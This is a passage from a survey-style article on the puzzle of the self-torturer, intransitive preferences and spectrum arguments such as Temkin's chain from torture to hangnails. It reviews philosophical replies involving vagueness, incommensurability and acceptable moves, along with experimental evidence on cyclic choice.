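Alice's memory might also mislead her. Suppose she keeps no record, and whenever she feels two similar currents in a row, her memory of the first shifts to match the second. She would then always think the last setting had felt the same as this one, even if it had not. In both cases, the distribution can still change as she goes up the dial. Voorhoeve and Binmore suspect that Quinn's assumption is attractive because people imagining the case think of a single pair of settings and compare them from memory.

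Quinn had foreseen part of this reply. A person who can't feel the difference between settings 1 and 2 may be able to tell them apart using a third setting. If 3 feels worse than 1 but no different from 2, then 1 and 2 must differ. Philosophers call this triangulation. Tenenbaum and Raffman quote Quinn's response that whether people can triangulate is an empirical question, that there might be steps too small for it, and that he wanted "such a case".

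Carlson argued in 1996 that no such case is possible, and Tenenbaum and Raffman, who otherwise defend the puzzle, also show this. Suppose the self-torturer can't directly tell any setting from the next, and triangulation never works, so that any setting he can't tell from one of two neighbours, he can't tell from the other either. He can't tell 1 from 2. Since 2 and 3 are neighbours, he can't tell 1 from 3. Since 3 and 4 are neighbours, he can't tell 1 from 4, and so on up to 1,000. But in Quinn's description, he can tell 1 from 1,000.

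### Whether unnoticed pain matters

A change in recorded frequencies matters to the self-torturer only if he has reason to care about it. The philosopher Richard Chappell argued that he does have reason to care, in a 2011 blog post with the same title as Quinn's article, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Chappell distinguishes two meanings of the claim that two pains seem the same. It may mean that a person can't tell them apart, or that they have the same feel. The two meanings differ because having the same feel is transitive, while being impossible to tell apart is not. So setting 1 may hurt a little more than setting 0, and be worse for the self-torturer, even if he can't detect the difference.

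Chappell adds that if pain and money can be weighed on a common scale, there is a best place to stop, although the self-torturer may not know where it is. He then faces an ordinary choice under uncertainty. He knows that at some setting the next turn will look like an improvement but won't be one, so he shouldn't always trust his preference for the next setting.

In the comments on the post, Joe Rachiele objected that this changes the subject. Quinn's self-torturer cares about an increase in pain only if he can notice it, and Quinn asked how a person with that preference should act. Chappell replied that the preference itself is unreasonable. He argued that how bad an option is must be transitive, so it can't follow a relation like "not noticeably more painful than", which isn't. Rachiele answered that Quinn might reject this premise and hold that even "better than" is not transitive. Tenenbaum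 and Raffman doubt the reply for the related reason that the self-torturer might care only about how he feels now.

In *Against the no-difference argument* (2023), Adam Elga tries to settle the matter without relying on anyone's reports of pain. He imagines a machine that applies current to a victim at levels from 0 to 1,000, where nobody could tell any level from the next. He asks whether it can be true that no level is worse for the victim than the one below it.

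His argument uses a lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets. In the milder version, ticket 1 gives the victim level 0, ticket 2 gives level 1, and so on up to level 999. In the harsher version, each ticket gives one level more. If no level is worse than the one below it, the victim is no worse off in the harsher version, whichever ticket comes up. It seems permissible to choose something that is certain not to make the victim worse off, at least when nothing else is at stake. And if it is permissible to choose the harsher version for him, that version can't be worse.

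But the two versions give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the harsher version replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with the same chance of horrible discomfort, so it is clearly worse. Elga concludes that either some level is worse than the one below it, or it can be wrong to do something that is certain not to make the victim worse off. The second possibility is hard to believe. His argument doesn't show at which level things get worse, and he points out that on some theories of vagueness there doesn't have to be a particular level where this happens.

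Adding Quinn's money to the lottery creates a problem for the self-torturer himself. On every ticket, he prefers the harsher version because it gives him another $10,000 for going one setting higher. But overall, the harsher version only replaces a chance of setting 0 with an equal chance of setting 1,000, which he thinks is much worse. So he seems to have reason to prefer each version to the other, in a single choice with no later steps to plan for. Someone who thinks his preferences are reasonable must accept that an option can be better on every ticket without being better overall.

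### Carlson's revised puzzle

Even if some step makes the pain worse, it doesn't follow that the self-torturer should refuse any step. In the example of settings 10 and 11, most people would accept one extra percentage point of slight discomfort for $10,000. Carlson revised the puzzle in 1996 with this in mind. In his version, each setting may hurt more than the last, but only slightly. Voorhoeve and Binmore have Alice reason that even if the next setting hurts a little more, $10,000 is a great benefit, so she should turn the dial. She can reason this way at every setting, but the total increase in pain still outweighs the total money.

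Alice's preferences are again cyclic, this time without Quinn's questionable assumption. To answer the revised puzzle, a defender of orthodox theory must show that at least one step is a bad bargain even though it adds only a little pain. Richard Chappell argues for this in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), using averages. Suppose the pain from 100 turns of the dial outweighs the money. Then, on average, each turn does more harm than good. If all the turns are equally worthwhile, every one is a bad bargain. If the first few are good bargains, perhaps because money matters less to a person who already has plenty, or because extra pain matters more to a person already in pain, then at least the hundredth turn must be a bad one.

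This agrees with orthodox theory, which holds that utility must fall somewhere between settings 0 and 1,000. An invented example shows how easily the self-torturer could miss the first bad bargain. Suppose that every $10,000 adds 10 units of utility, and that the added pain from each turn subtracts slightly more than the last. The first turn's pain subtracts 0.02 units, the second's 0.04, and so on, up to 20 units for the thousandth.

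| Turn | Value of the money | Cost of the added pain | Total gain since setting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 0.02 | 9.98 |
| 250th | 10 | 5 | 1,872.5 |
| 500th | 10 | 10 | 2,495 |
| 750th | 10 | 15 | 1,867.5 |
| 1,000th | 10 | 20 | −10 |

He does best by stopping at 499 or 500. Every later turn makes him worse off, but the 501st harms him only 0.02 units more than the 500th, so he would be unlikely to notice that he had begun to lose by continuing. Comparing his position with where he started would not alert him in time either, because he remains better off than at the start until he reaches setting 999, where his total gain is exactly zero.

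Chappell thinks the argument leaves no real puzzle. But it assumes that every setting has a numerical value, and the self-torturer's preferences don't allow this. Quinn could accept the arithmetic and deny that it applies. The argument does show that he would then have to hold that 1,000 changes can each be an improvement and together be a disaster, so the value of the whole series is not the sum of the values of its steps. Chappell finds this incoherent, whereas Quinn's defenders think the self-torturer's case is an example of it.

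### Comparing pain with pain and money with money

If one of the steps is a bad bargain, it is odd that all of them look good. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain this by a shortcut that people use when they compare options that differ in several respects. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied it first, and the economist Ariel Rubinstein described it as a procedure with three stages. Suppose someone is choosing between two combinations of pain and money:

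1. She checks whether one combination has both less pain and more money. If so, she chooses it.
2. If not, she checks whether the two amounts of pain are similar, and whether the two amounts of money are. If only one of these pairs is similar, she ignores it and chooses by the other.
3. If she still has no answer, she uses some other rule.

Voorhoeve and Binmore give an example of how this can lead to a loop. An employer compares applicants on intelligence and experience. She treats two scores as similar if they are no more than one point apart. When the first two stages don't decide between two applicants, she chooses the more intelligent one.

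| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

She ignores intelligence when choosing between x and y, because their scores are one point apart, and chooses x for the extra experience. She chooses y over z for the same reason. But x and z are two points apart in intelligence and four in experience, so she can't ignore either difference, and she goes on to the third stage and chooses z. She therefore prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

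Alice does the same with the dial. The expected pain at neighbouring settings is similar but the money is not, so she ignores the pain and chooses the higher setting. She does this a thousand times. But when she compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, the pain is no longer similar, so she prefers setting 0.

Voorhoeve and Binmore admit that the fit isn't perfect. Near the top of the dial, the self-torturer compares, for example, $9,900,000 with $9,910,000. She might regard those amounts as similar too, in which case the second stage would not settle her choice and she might stop. They suggest that Quinn could avoid this by raising the payment for turns at higher settings.

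The shortcut is useful because comparing pain with pain and money with money is easier than working out how much money a certain amount of pain is worth. But it lets Alice avoid asking whether $10,000 is worth the extra discomfort, which is the question she most needs to answer. People don't usually notice this weakness because few situations expose it. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore don't call the shortcut irrational in general, but they say it is a mistake to use it in a situation like Alice's if a more reliable method is available and not too difficult.

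### How often people really go round in loops

Whether this explanation is right depends partly on whether people choose this way. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to show that people's preferences form loops consistently and predictably under the right conditions. Some of his experiments used gambles that differed in the chance of winning and the size of the prize, and others used applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility.

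In each case he built a series of options rather like the dial. From one option to the next, the most important feature improved very slightly while another got noticeably worse. A series of gambles might begin with a 30% chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble would raise the chance by four percentage points and lower the prize by 25 cents, ending with a 46% chance of $4.00. Someone who finds 30% and 34% similar will choose between those two gambles by the prize and take the first. The same happens at every step, so they prefer each gamble to the next. But 46% is clearly better than 30%, so they may prefer the last gamble to the first.

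Tversky got people to choose in loops by presenting them with pairs from such series. When he told them what they had done, they usually thought they had made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore take this to support their view that such preferences are not fully considered. They add that a person may not know where the mistake was, and may feel drawn to the same choices a second time. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the subjects' reaction counts against comparing them to the self-torturer, since people who understand his predicament don't know how to revise their preferences.

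Later researchers questioned whether Tversky had found loops. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, report that his conclusion stayed controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. *Risky decision making*, an article on a related mechanism, lists further disputes about his analysis and about other researchers' claimed evidence of loops. These disputes arise because transitive models could also explain the data.

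This can happen when a person's preferences vary from one occasion to another. Suppose a woman is choosing between A, B and C. A third of the time she ranks them A, B, C, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. If researchers offer her each pair many times, she will choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Her majority choices form a loop, although her ranking on each occasion is transitive. Occasional errors, such as pressing the wrong button, complicate the data further.

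Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies in which humans or animals seemed to choose intransitively. They concluded that unambiguous evidence that individuals violate transitivity was still lacking, and that such a claim needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found evidence on the other side. They designed pairs of lotteries using the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, a little-known result about which of two lotteries is likely to pay more. In an example with the same structure, lottery A pays $3, $5 or $7, lottery B pays $2, $4 or $9, and lottery C pays $1, $6 or $8, with equal chances of each prize. A pays more than B five times in nine, B pays more than C five times in nine, and C pays more than A five times in nine.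 A person who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the experiment, such cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after Butler and Pogrebna had considered explanations that combined transitive preferences with chance.

This evidence suggests that people sometimes choose in loops when researchers design the options to produce them, but it does not show that they do so often. If most people avoid loops, a common shortcut is less likely to explain why the self-torturer's preferences seem so natural. Voorhoeve and Binmore would still be right that anyone who used the shortcut on Quinn's dial would end up with cyclic preferences. None of these experiments offered money for a lifetime of pain, and even a reliable count of loops in the laboratory would not show whether the self-torturer's preferences are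 reasonable.

### Valuing every setting from a distance

Voorhoeve and Binmore advise Alice to stop comparing neighbouring settings and compare each setting with a single distant one. Suppose she uses setting 0 as the baseline. For each other setting, she asks how much money she would need to receive at 0 to be indifferent between staying and moving there. If she would rather stay, she asks how much she would pay to do so. To avoid using the shortcut again, she orders the settings so that each is very different from the one before.

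For example, she might need $60,000 to be indifferent between staying at 0 and moving to setting 11, where she would have $110,000 and a little discomfort. She might pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749, where she would have $7,490,000 and spend her life in great or very great pain. Setting 11 is therefore better than setting 749, and the best setting is the one for which she would need the most money to stay at 0. Since every setting gets a single number, the ranking is transitive, so it can't match all of her original preferences.

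The method doesn't work for settings very close to the baseline, because Alice would again be comparing options with similar amounts of pain. If she suspects that one of those settings is the best, she should compare it and its rivals from a baseline far from all of them. She can also check her results by choosing directly between settings far apart, such as 11 and 749, or by repeating the exercise with setting 1,000 as the baseline. At setting 1,000, she might be indifferent between moving to 11 and getting another $2,000,000, and between moving to 749 and getting another $500,000, which would agree with her earlier ranking.

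If her answers still conflict, Voorhoeve and Binmore say she should ask which judgements she trusts more, revise the others, and check again until the answers fit together. Their example is Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. The French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between some gambles, and Savage's choices broke the rules of his own theory. Savage then described the same gambles in another way and changed his mind. He still felt drawn to his first choices, but he thought he had corrected an error.

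Like Quinn's filtered series, Alice's method leaves out comparisons between settings that are hard to tell apart, and it may give only a rough answer. A person who can say that being at setting 300 would be worth about $2,000,000 to her may have no idea whether 301 would be worth slightly more or less. But Quinn and Carlson used comparisons between distant settings to make a plan, and they still allowed that a man who had stopped at 300 would prefer 301. Voorhoeve and Binmore use them to correct that preference. If 300 is the best setting for Alice, she is wrong to prefer 301, and she doesn't need a plan to protect her from that preference.

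This makes stopping easy to explain, but suppose that someone offered Alice only settings 300 and 301, with no further offers to come. Voorhoeve and Binmore are committed to saying that, if 300 is the best setting on the dial, she ought to turn down $10,000 to avoid a change in pain that she might not be able to notice. White thinks that a person in this position may always take the money, and that anyone who denies this is denying that there was ever a puzzle.

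## 1996 to the present: chains of small steps and whether "better" and "acceptable" carry along them

Quinn's claim that no turn of the dial makes the pain worse was an obvious target for defenders of orthodox theory. In the late 1990s the American philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin described series of outcomes that don't depend on that claim. A person can feel the difference at every step, and each outcome seems worse than the one before, yet the last still seems better than the first.

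Rachels and Temkin also wrote about value, whereas Quinn had written about one man's preferences. According to Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Quinn took "better than" to be transitive even though rational preference is not. Rachels and Temkin doubted that "better than" is transitive. A critic can always reply to Quinn that the self-torturer should have different preferences, but if "better than" can form a loop, nobody can remove it by changing their preferences.

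A loop of that kind would undermine much ordinary reasoning. People often choose by elimination, dropping B because A is better and then dropping A because C is better. If B is also better than C, they end up with an option worse than one they rejected. Asgeirsson adds that many standard models in game theory, decision theory and economics assume transitivity.

### From agony to a hangnail

Rachels's 1998 chain begins with a year of excruciating agony. The next outcome is 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and the last is 10^50 years of very mild pain. Temkin had published a version in 1996, with credit to Rachels, in which the duration only doubles at each step and the final pain is a hangnail. The table gives a chain of 26 outcomes on Temkin's pattern. The intensity scores are invented, and a score of 2 stands for a hangnail.

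| Outcome | Intensity | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 1 |
| B | 26 | 2 |
| C | 25 | 4 |
| M | 15 | 4,096 |
| N | 14 | 8,192 |
| Y | 3 | 16,777,216 |
| Z | 2 | 33,554,432 |

The lives in question are equally long and contain nothing good or bad apart from the pain. B seems worse than A because it involves almost the same agony for twice as long. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on down to Z. But most people think Z is better than A. They would put up with a hangnail for any length of time to escape a year of torture.

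The chain closely resembles Quinn's dial when followed in reverse, from Z to A. Each step halves the duration of the pain and makes it only slightly more intense, so each step looks like an improvement, but the series ends in agony.

### The premises

Pummer (2017) states the argument exactly in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*. "Spectrum argument" is Temkin's name for an argument that links two very different outcomes by a chain of small changes. This one has three premises:

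- **Finite Spectrum.** There is a finite list of pain intensities, from torture to a hangnail, in which neighbouring intensities differ only slightly. "Slightly" means just perceptibly, and by no more than the difference between a hangnail and no pain.
- **Tradeoffs.** Let Y be an intensity slightly below X. However many years n a person spends at X, there is a number m for which m years at Y would be worse.
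- **Transitivity.** The relation "worse than" is transitive.

The argument starts with two years of torture. Tradeoffs implies that some number of years of pain at the next lower intensity is worse, and that some longer time at the intensity below that is worse still. The list of intensities is finite, so repeating this step eventually reaches a hangnail. By Transitivity, some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture, a conclusion Pummer calls Hangnails for Torture. Anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the premises.

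Binmore and Voorhoeve objected in 2003 that the argument resembled Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If the size of a "slight" drop may vary, the intensities could run 3, then 2.5, then 2.33, getting closer to 2 forever without reaching it. The chain would never get to a hangnail, so the argument would not count against transitivity. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson thinks this is a technical flaw that is easy to repair. Rachels and Temkin can set the size of the drop in advance, which makes the premise no less plausible, or they can point out that people can distinguish only finitely many levels of pain. Pummer's premises include the first repair.

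In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, Voorhoeve explains the intuitions about this chain differently. He attributes them to the habit of ignoring differences between similar amounts, which he and Binmore had found in the self-torturer. This explanation leaves open whether the judgements are mistaken, since a person can reach a true belief by a shortcut.

### Whether "better than" is transitive by its meaning

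The British philosopher John Broome holds that comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. Anyone who understands "taller than" knows, without measuring anyone, that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Broome thinks "better than" works the same way, so a counterexample to its transitivity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. He also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, so he can accept that enough years of a hangnail would be worse than torture.

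Nebel (2018) reports Temkin's answer in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*. Temkin grants that "better than" may well have a sense that is transitive by logic or language. But he thinks another relation matters for deciding what to do, in which one outcome is better than another if a person would have most reason to prefer it. He thinks this relation need not be transitive, whatever word people use for it. The reply seems fair, because if Broome is right about the word, a person who accepts all the judgements about the chain has to stop using "better" for them but hasn't learned which of them is false.

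In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Temkin explains how such a relation could fail to be transitive by contrasting two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, and the better of two outcomes is the one with more goodness. The relation is transitive because amounts of goodness can be ranked like heights. On the Essentially Comparative View, an outcome sometimes has no degree of goodness by itself, or its degree of goodness doesn't determine how it compares with others. The factors that matter may then change with the pair being compared.

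Temkin thinks people do judge this way. On his First Standard View, a slightly smaller benefit for many more people can be better than a slightly larger one for fewer. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of *Rethinking the Good* illustrates this by comparing a large group of patients whose cancer goes into remission with a smaller group whose cancer was slightly more serious. On his Second Standard View, some differences in quality are so great that numbers can't make up for them. The first view applies to neighbouring outcomes such as A and B, where duration counts, and the second applies to A and Z, where it doesn't.

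Temkin does not conclude that people should give up transitivity. He writes that he is "loath to deny" it and equally unwilling to give up the judgements that conflict with it, and he calls the hope of reconciling them without giving up much "a fool's quest". Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that the beliefs conflict, but most of Temkin's examples do not incline him to deny transitivity. The exception is a case involving infinity, which troubles him.

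### What a loop would cost

Nebel argues that people who accept the loop, whom he calls cyclists, have to give up more than transitivity. He adds the same amount of ecstasy, say three years, to every outcome in the chain, and supposes that this is just enough to make A, with its single year of agony, neutral overall. Further along the chain, D contains eight years of pain almost as bad as torture and the same three years of ecstasy, so D is bad.

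He then relies on what he calls the badness principle, that anything worse than something bad is bad. E is worse than D, so E is bad. F is worse than E, so F is bad, and so on to Z. Cyclists also say that A is worse than Z, so A must be bad, but A was neutral. This argument doesn't use transitivity. If a loop contains one bad outcome, the badness principle implies that every outcome in it is bad.

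Cyclists can reject the badness principle, and Temkin uses an example about hair to suggest why. Suppose someone keeps adding hair to a head while distributing it a little less evenly each time. Every change seems to make the head hairier, but in the end it has a large bald spot and isn't hairy. Temkin thinks this shows that the standards for "hairy" can differ from those for "hairier than". Nebel finds this hard to believe, because whatever makes one head hairier than another should also bear on whether it is hairy. He adds that a person who rejects the matching principle for "good" could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, but not want the second. He doubts that anyone could have such attitudes.

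Elga (2023) uses a lottery to raise a similar difficulty for cyclists. Suppose it gives an equal chance of each outcome from A to Y. Moving every ticket one step along the chain would make the outcome worse whichever ticket came up, yet the only overall effect would be to replace a chance of torture with an equal chance of a hangnail.

### Hypersensitivity

People who keep transitivity and reject Hangnails for Torture usually reject Tradeoffs. Pummer describes two ways to do this and finds both hard to accept. One is to say that extra time in pain adds less and less badness, up to a limit. The table compares two rules for scoring the badness of outcomes in the 26-step chain. The first multiplies intensity by years, and the second multiplies intensity by years ÷ (years + 1), so the second score never exceeds the intensity, however long the pain lasts.

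| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Score without a limit | Score with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 1 | 27 | 13.5 |
| E | 23 | 16 | 368 | 21.6 |
| F | 22 | 32 | 704 | 21.3 |
| N | 14 | 8,192 | 114,688 | 14.0 |
| O | 13 | 16,384 | 212,992 | 13.0 |
| Z | 2 | 33,554,432 | 67,108,864 | 2.0 |

Without a limit, the outcomes get worse all the way to Z, so torture is the least bad. With a limit, they get worse only as far as E and then improve, so Z is better than A and there is no loop. But the limit also means that pain at intensity 21 can never score more than 21, however long it lasts, so even a million years of it would count as better than F, which is 32 years of pain just perceptibly more intense.

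Pummer credits the philosopher Caspar Hare with an example that shows the problem with any such limit. Someone must choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means immediate death and tails means a very long period of pain followed by death. In the second, heads means a candy bar and then death, while tails means the same pain for vastly longer and then death. If extra duration counts for almost nothing once a pain is long enough, the second toss is the better choice because of the candy bar, which is very hard to believe.

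The other way to reject Tradeoffs is to say that some slight difference in intensity outweighs any difference in duration. A person might hold that pain at intensity 14 is never worse than 4,096 years of pain at 15, even if the milder pain lasts a trillion years. Pummer thinks this is fanatical about small differences. Both ways of rejecting Tradeoffs support the general claim that badness is extremely sensitive to intensity compared with duration, which he calls "Hypersensitivity".

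Rejecting transitivity may not avoid Hypersensitivity either. Pummer builds a second argument that reaches Hangnails for Torture without using transitivity, because it compares every outcome only with two years of torture. Three years of torture are plainly worse than two. If some length of time at a given intensity is worse than two years of torture, it seems that some longer time at a just perceptibly lower intensity must be worse too, because the extra time makes up for the drop. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that some length of time with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

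Pummer concludes that Rachels's and Temkin's judgements already conflict with one another, so their conflict with transitivity is only a weak reason to reject it. His case depends on the claim that anyone who says extra time can make up for slightly less pain when comparing neighbouring steps in the chain should say the same when comparing each of those steps with torture. A defender of the Essentially Comparative View could deny this by saying that different factors matter in comparisons with torture. Pummer replies that Temkin still finds transitivity plausible despite his sympathy for that view, so he should find this claim plausible too.

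That reply is not conclusive, but the defender has a further problem. If no number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture, and three years of torture are worse than two, then the list must contain two neighbouring intensities, only the higher of which would be worse than two years of torture if it lasted long enough. So someone who rejects transitivity to keep Tradeoffs must still accept a just perceptible difference that no duration can offset. Only those who accept Hangnails for Torture avoid this.

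### The reply that the chain is a disguised heap

Pummer thinks the most popular objection to spectrum arguments may be that they resemble the paradox of the heap, since both move by small steps from a plausible start to an implausible end. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose work on population made such chains famous, rejected the comparison because each step in the paradox supposedly makes no difference, while each step in a spectrum argument supposedly makes the outcome better or worse. Temkin rejects it for another reason. He thinks that once people see that one hair makes an insignificant difference to baldness, not literally no difference, they can tidy up their use of "bald" and the paradox disappears. Morality can't be tidied up that way, he thinks, because it is not a matter of convention.

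Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, shows that the difference in form isn't decisive. He describes a chain of pleasures, each twice as long as the last and slightly less intense, from ecstasy to something barely noticeable. He says one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity over time. This relation is transitive, and no pleasure outdoes itself. Each pleasure in the chain seems to outdo the one before it, since a slight drop in intensity doesn't seem enough to end ecstasy. But the last pleasure isn't ecstatic, so it doesn't outdo the first.

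The fault here is clearly the vagueness of "ecstatic". The chain has the same structure as Temkin's, with steps that supposedly make a difference, but it is only another form of the paradox of the heap. Parfit's objection would wrongly imply that it isn't. Thomas adds that every spectrum argument produces an argument about heaps. For the pain chain, the vague description could be "an intensity at which some length of time is worse than two years of torture", which clearly applies to torture and, most people think, clearly doesn't apply to a hangnail.

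Thomas illustrates the reply with supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. On this theory, a vague word can be made precise in many permissible ways, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose there are 25 ways to make "worse than" precise for a chain of 26 outcomes, A to Z, and on each way a different step is the only one that does not lead to a worse outcome. Each claim that an outcome is worse than the one before it is then true on 24 of the 25 ways, or 96%, so people can hardly be blamed for accepting it. But the 25 claims are not all true together on any of the ways, and Z can be better than A on every one.

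This explains why Tradeoffs seems so plausible without making it true. It doesn't remove Hypersensitivity, because each way of making "worse than" precise has a step where a slight drop in intensity outweighs any length of time. Thomas replies that, on theories of this kind, there is already a first intensity that isn't ecstatic but no fact about where it lies. He doesn't claim that vagueness is the best explanation of every spectrum argument, only that no general objection rules it out.

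Asgeirsson thinks the reply fails against both Temkin and Quinn. Someone removing grains from a heap has direct reason to accept the first claim, that a million grains make a heap, but reaches the doubtful claims only by repeating a rule. In the pain chain, a person can compare any two neighbouring pains directly and find the longer one worse, without going through the earlier steps. Asgeirsson concludes that a logic that forbids long chains of inference would block the paradox of the heap but not Temkin's argument.

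The objection is right about how people reach the judgements, but it doesn't show that all of them are true. Thomas has an account of how 25 judgements could each be convincing without all being true. If a person can't tell a claim that holds on 96% of the ways of making its vague words precise from one that holds on all of them, checking each pair directly won't reveal the exception. Nebel also tentatively suggests that spectrum arguments are versions of the paradox of the heap.

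### Neighbours that cannot be ranked

A third group of replies rejects the assumption that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) calls two things incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. A person may rank neither of two careers above the other, and still not do so when one of them pays an extra $1,000 a year. If the careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made the better-paid one better.

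If some neighbouring outcomes in the chain are incommensurable, then not every outcome is worse than the one before it, and the argument fails. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, proposes a reply of this kind and suggests that people who can't rank their options reasonably follow a rule of thumb of keeping to the status quo.

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, examine whether such replies save transitivity. They find that the replies work formally but require very acute incommensurability, a drawback their defenders had not noticed. The 26-outcome chain helps show why. Suppose that M and N are the only incommensurable neighbours. Each step from A to M makes things worse, so M is worse than A. A is worse than Z. Z is worse than N, because each step from N to Z also makes things worse. By transitivity,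 M is worse than N, so they aren't incommensurable after all.

One unrankable pair is therefore not enough. Suppose instead that N is incommensurable with both its neighbours, M and O. The same reasoning now makes M worse than O, which is consistent. But N can't be worse than A, because A is worse than Z and Z is worse than O, so N would be worse than O. N can't be better than A either, because M is worse than A, so M would be worse than N. N is therefore incommensurable with A, and similar reasoning makes it incommensurable with Z. On this view, 8,192 years of considerable pain (N) are neither better nor worse than a year of torture (A) or a hangnail (Z), although the torture is far worse than the hangnail. Handfield and Rabinowicz call this radical incommensurability.

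Pummer makes a related objection. Tradeoffs requires only that a slightly milder pain be worse if it lasts long enough, so anyone who rejects it by appealing to incommensurability must say that the milder pain is never worse than the more severe one, however long it lasts. Pummer considers this only slightly more plausible than saying that the milder pain is always better. Thomas asks why, if two neighbouring pains can't be ranked, everyone is so strongly inclined to think the longer one worse, not the shorter one. He suggests combining the two replies, so that some neighbouring pains are incommensurable but the claim that the longer one is worse is still nearly true.

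Philosophers also dispute whether incommensurability exists. Broome has argued that apparent cases are really cases of vagueness, in which it is unsettled which of the usual relations holds. Rabinowicz doubts his argument. The American philosopher Ruth Chang uses a chain of small steps to argue for a fourth relation, being "on a par". Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor she calls Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She imagines improving Talentlessi a little at a time, in one respect at a time, until he is as creative as Michelangelo. She thinks such a small change can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. But neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equally creative, so she concludes that a fourth relation must hold between them.

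Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this is another version of the paradox of the heap. Chang had answered the charge by arguing that the hard cases aren't borderline cases of "more creative". Elson replies that "comparable with Mozart" could have a vague boundary even if Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable. If he is right, one of the arguments for incommensurability has the flaw that other philosophers see in the spectrum argument. Herlitz (2020) adds in *Spectrum arguments, parity and persistency* that Chang's relation blocks spectrum arguments only on a particular account of its persistence.

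### Acceptable outcomes and acceptable moves

The debate so far has been about "better than". In ordinary life, people who go along a chain of small steps more often say that each step is acceptable, which can mean several things:

- the outcome is acceptable, as a judgement of that outcome by itself;
- moving from one outcome to another is acceptable;
- the new outcome is better than the old one.

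An example shows how these claims differ. Patients at a clinic wait 20 minutes on average, and for simplicity only the length of the wait matters. The managers accept any single change that adds no more than five minutes, but they would never accept a single change from 20 minutes to an hour. They then make eight changes that each add five minutes, and the wait reaches an hour. "Better than" is transitive here, because a shorter wait is always better, and every change made things worse. But "is an acceptable move from" held at each of the eight steps and doesn't hold between the first outcome and the last, so it is not transitive. If a wait of more than 45 minutes is unacceptable in itself, the sixth change, from 45 minutes to 50, met the managers' rule but led from an acceptable outcome to an unacceptable one.

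The managers accepted losses, but the same thing can happen when no step is a loss. Suppose a woman can't rank a teaching job against a research job, and a slight difference in pay wouldn't settle it. She could acceptably exchange the teaching job at $60,000 for the research job, and then the research job for the teaching job at $59,000, because neither exchange leaves her with a worse job than the one she gave up. But she has then lost $1,000 for nothing, and nobody would call it acceptable to exchange the teaching job at $60,000 directly for the same job at $59,000. Again "better than" is transitive, and the only pair it ranks is the teaching job at its two salaries.

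An acceptable starting point and a series of acceptable moves therefore do not guarantee an acceptable end. If "better than" is transitive, a series of improvements from an acceptable starting point does seem to guarantee one, because the last outcome is better than the first. The self-torturer turns the dial because he can't feel the change and gets another $10,000. At most, this makes each turn acceptable. Showing that each setting is better than the one below it would take a further argument, and if "better than" is transitive, no such argument can succeed for all thousand turns, because setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0.

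The clinic's managers might answer that a move to an unacceptable outcome is never acceptable, however small the change, so the move from 45 minutes to 50 broke their own rule. The revised rule would stop them in time, but to apply it they would first have to decide how long a wait is too long, which they could not do by comparing the new wait with the old one.

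## 2012 to 2016: goals with vague limits, and the reply that the puzzle is a paradox of the heap

Few goals have an exact limit like the clinic's 45 minutes. Someone who wants to be reasonably comfortable can't name the exact level of pain at which she would stop being comfortable. In 2012 Tenenbaum and Raffman argued that most human aims are like this, and that orthodox theory gets the self-torturer wrong because it can't accommodate them. Their solution doesn't require the self-torturer to make a plan or change her preferences. In 2016 Elson replied that the vagueness of such aims is the same kind that produces the paradox of the heap, and that a utility maximiser can handle it.

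### Projects with no exact point of completion

Tenenbaum and Raffman call an aim a vague project when there is no definite moment at which it is completed. Their main example is writing a book, where it is vague how good the book has to be and how long it may take. Finishing it takes many small acts of work, but the writer could skip any one of them and still finish. At many moments she would rather do something else, and the preference looks sensible because a single minute of work is so unlikely to matter. But if she acted on it every time, she would never finish the book.

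Suppose she considers reading one more newspaper article at four o'clock one Sunday but goes back to work instead. When the book is done, she realises that reading the article would have made no difference. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she is unlikely to regret going back to work, and that it would be reasonable for her not to regret it.

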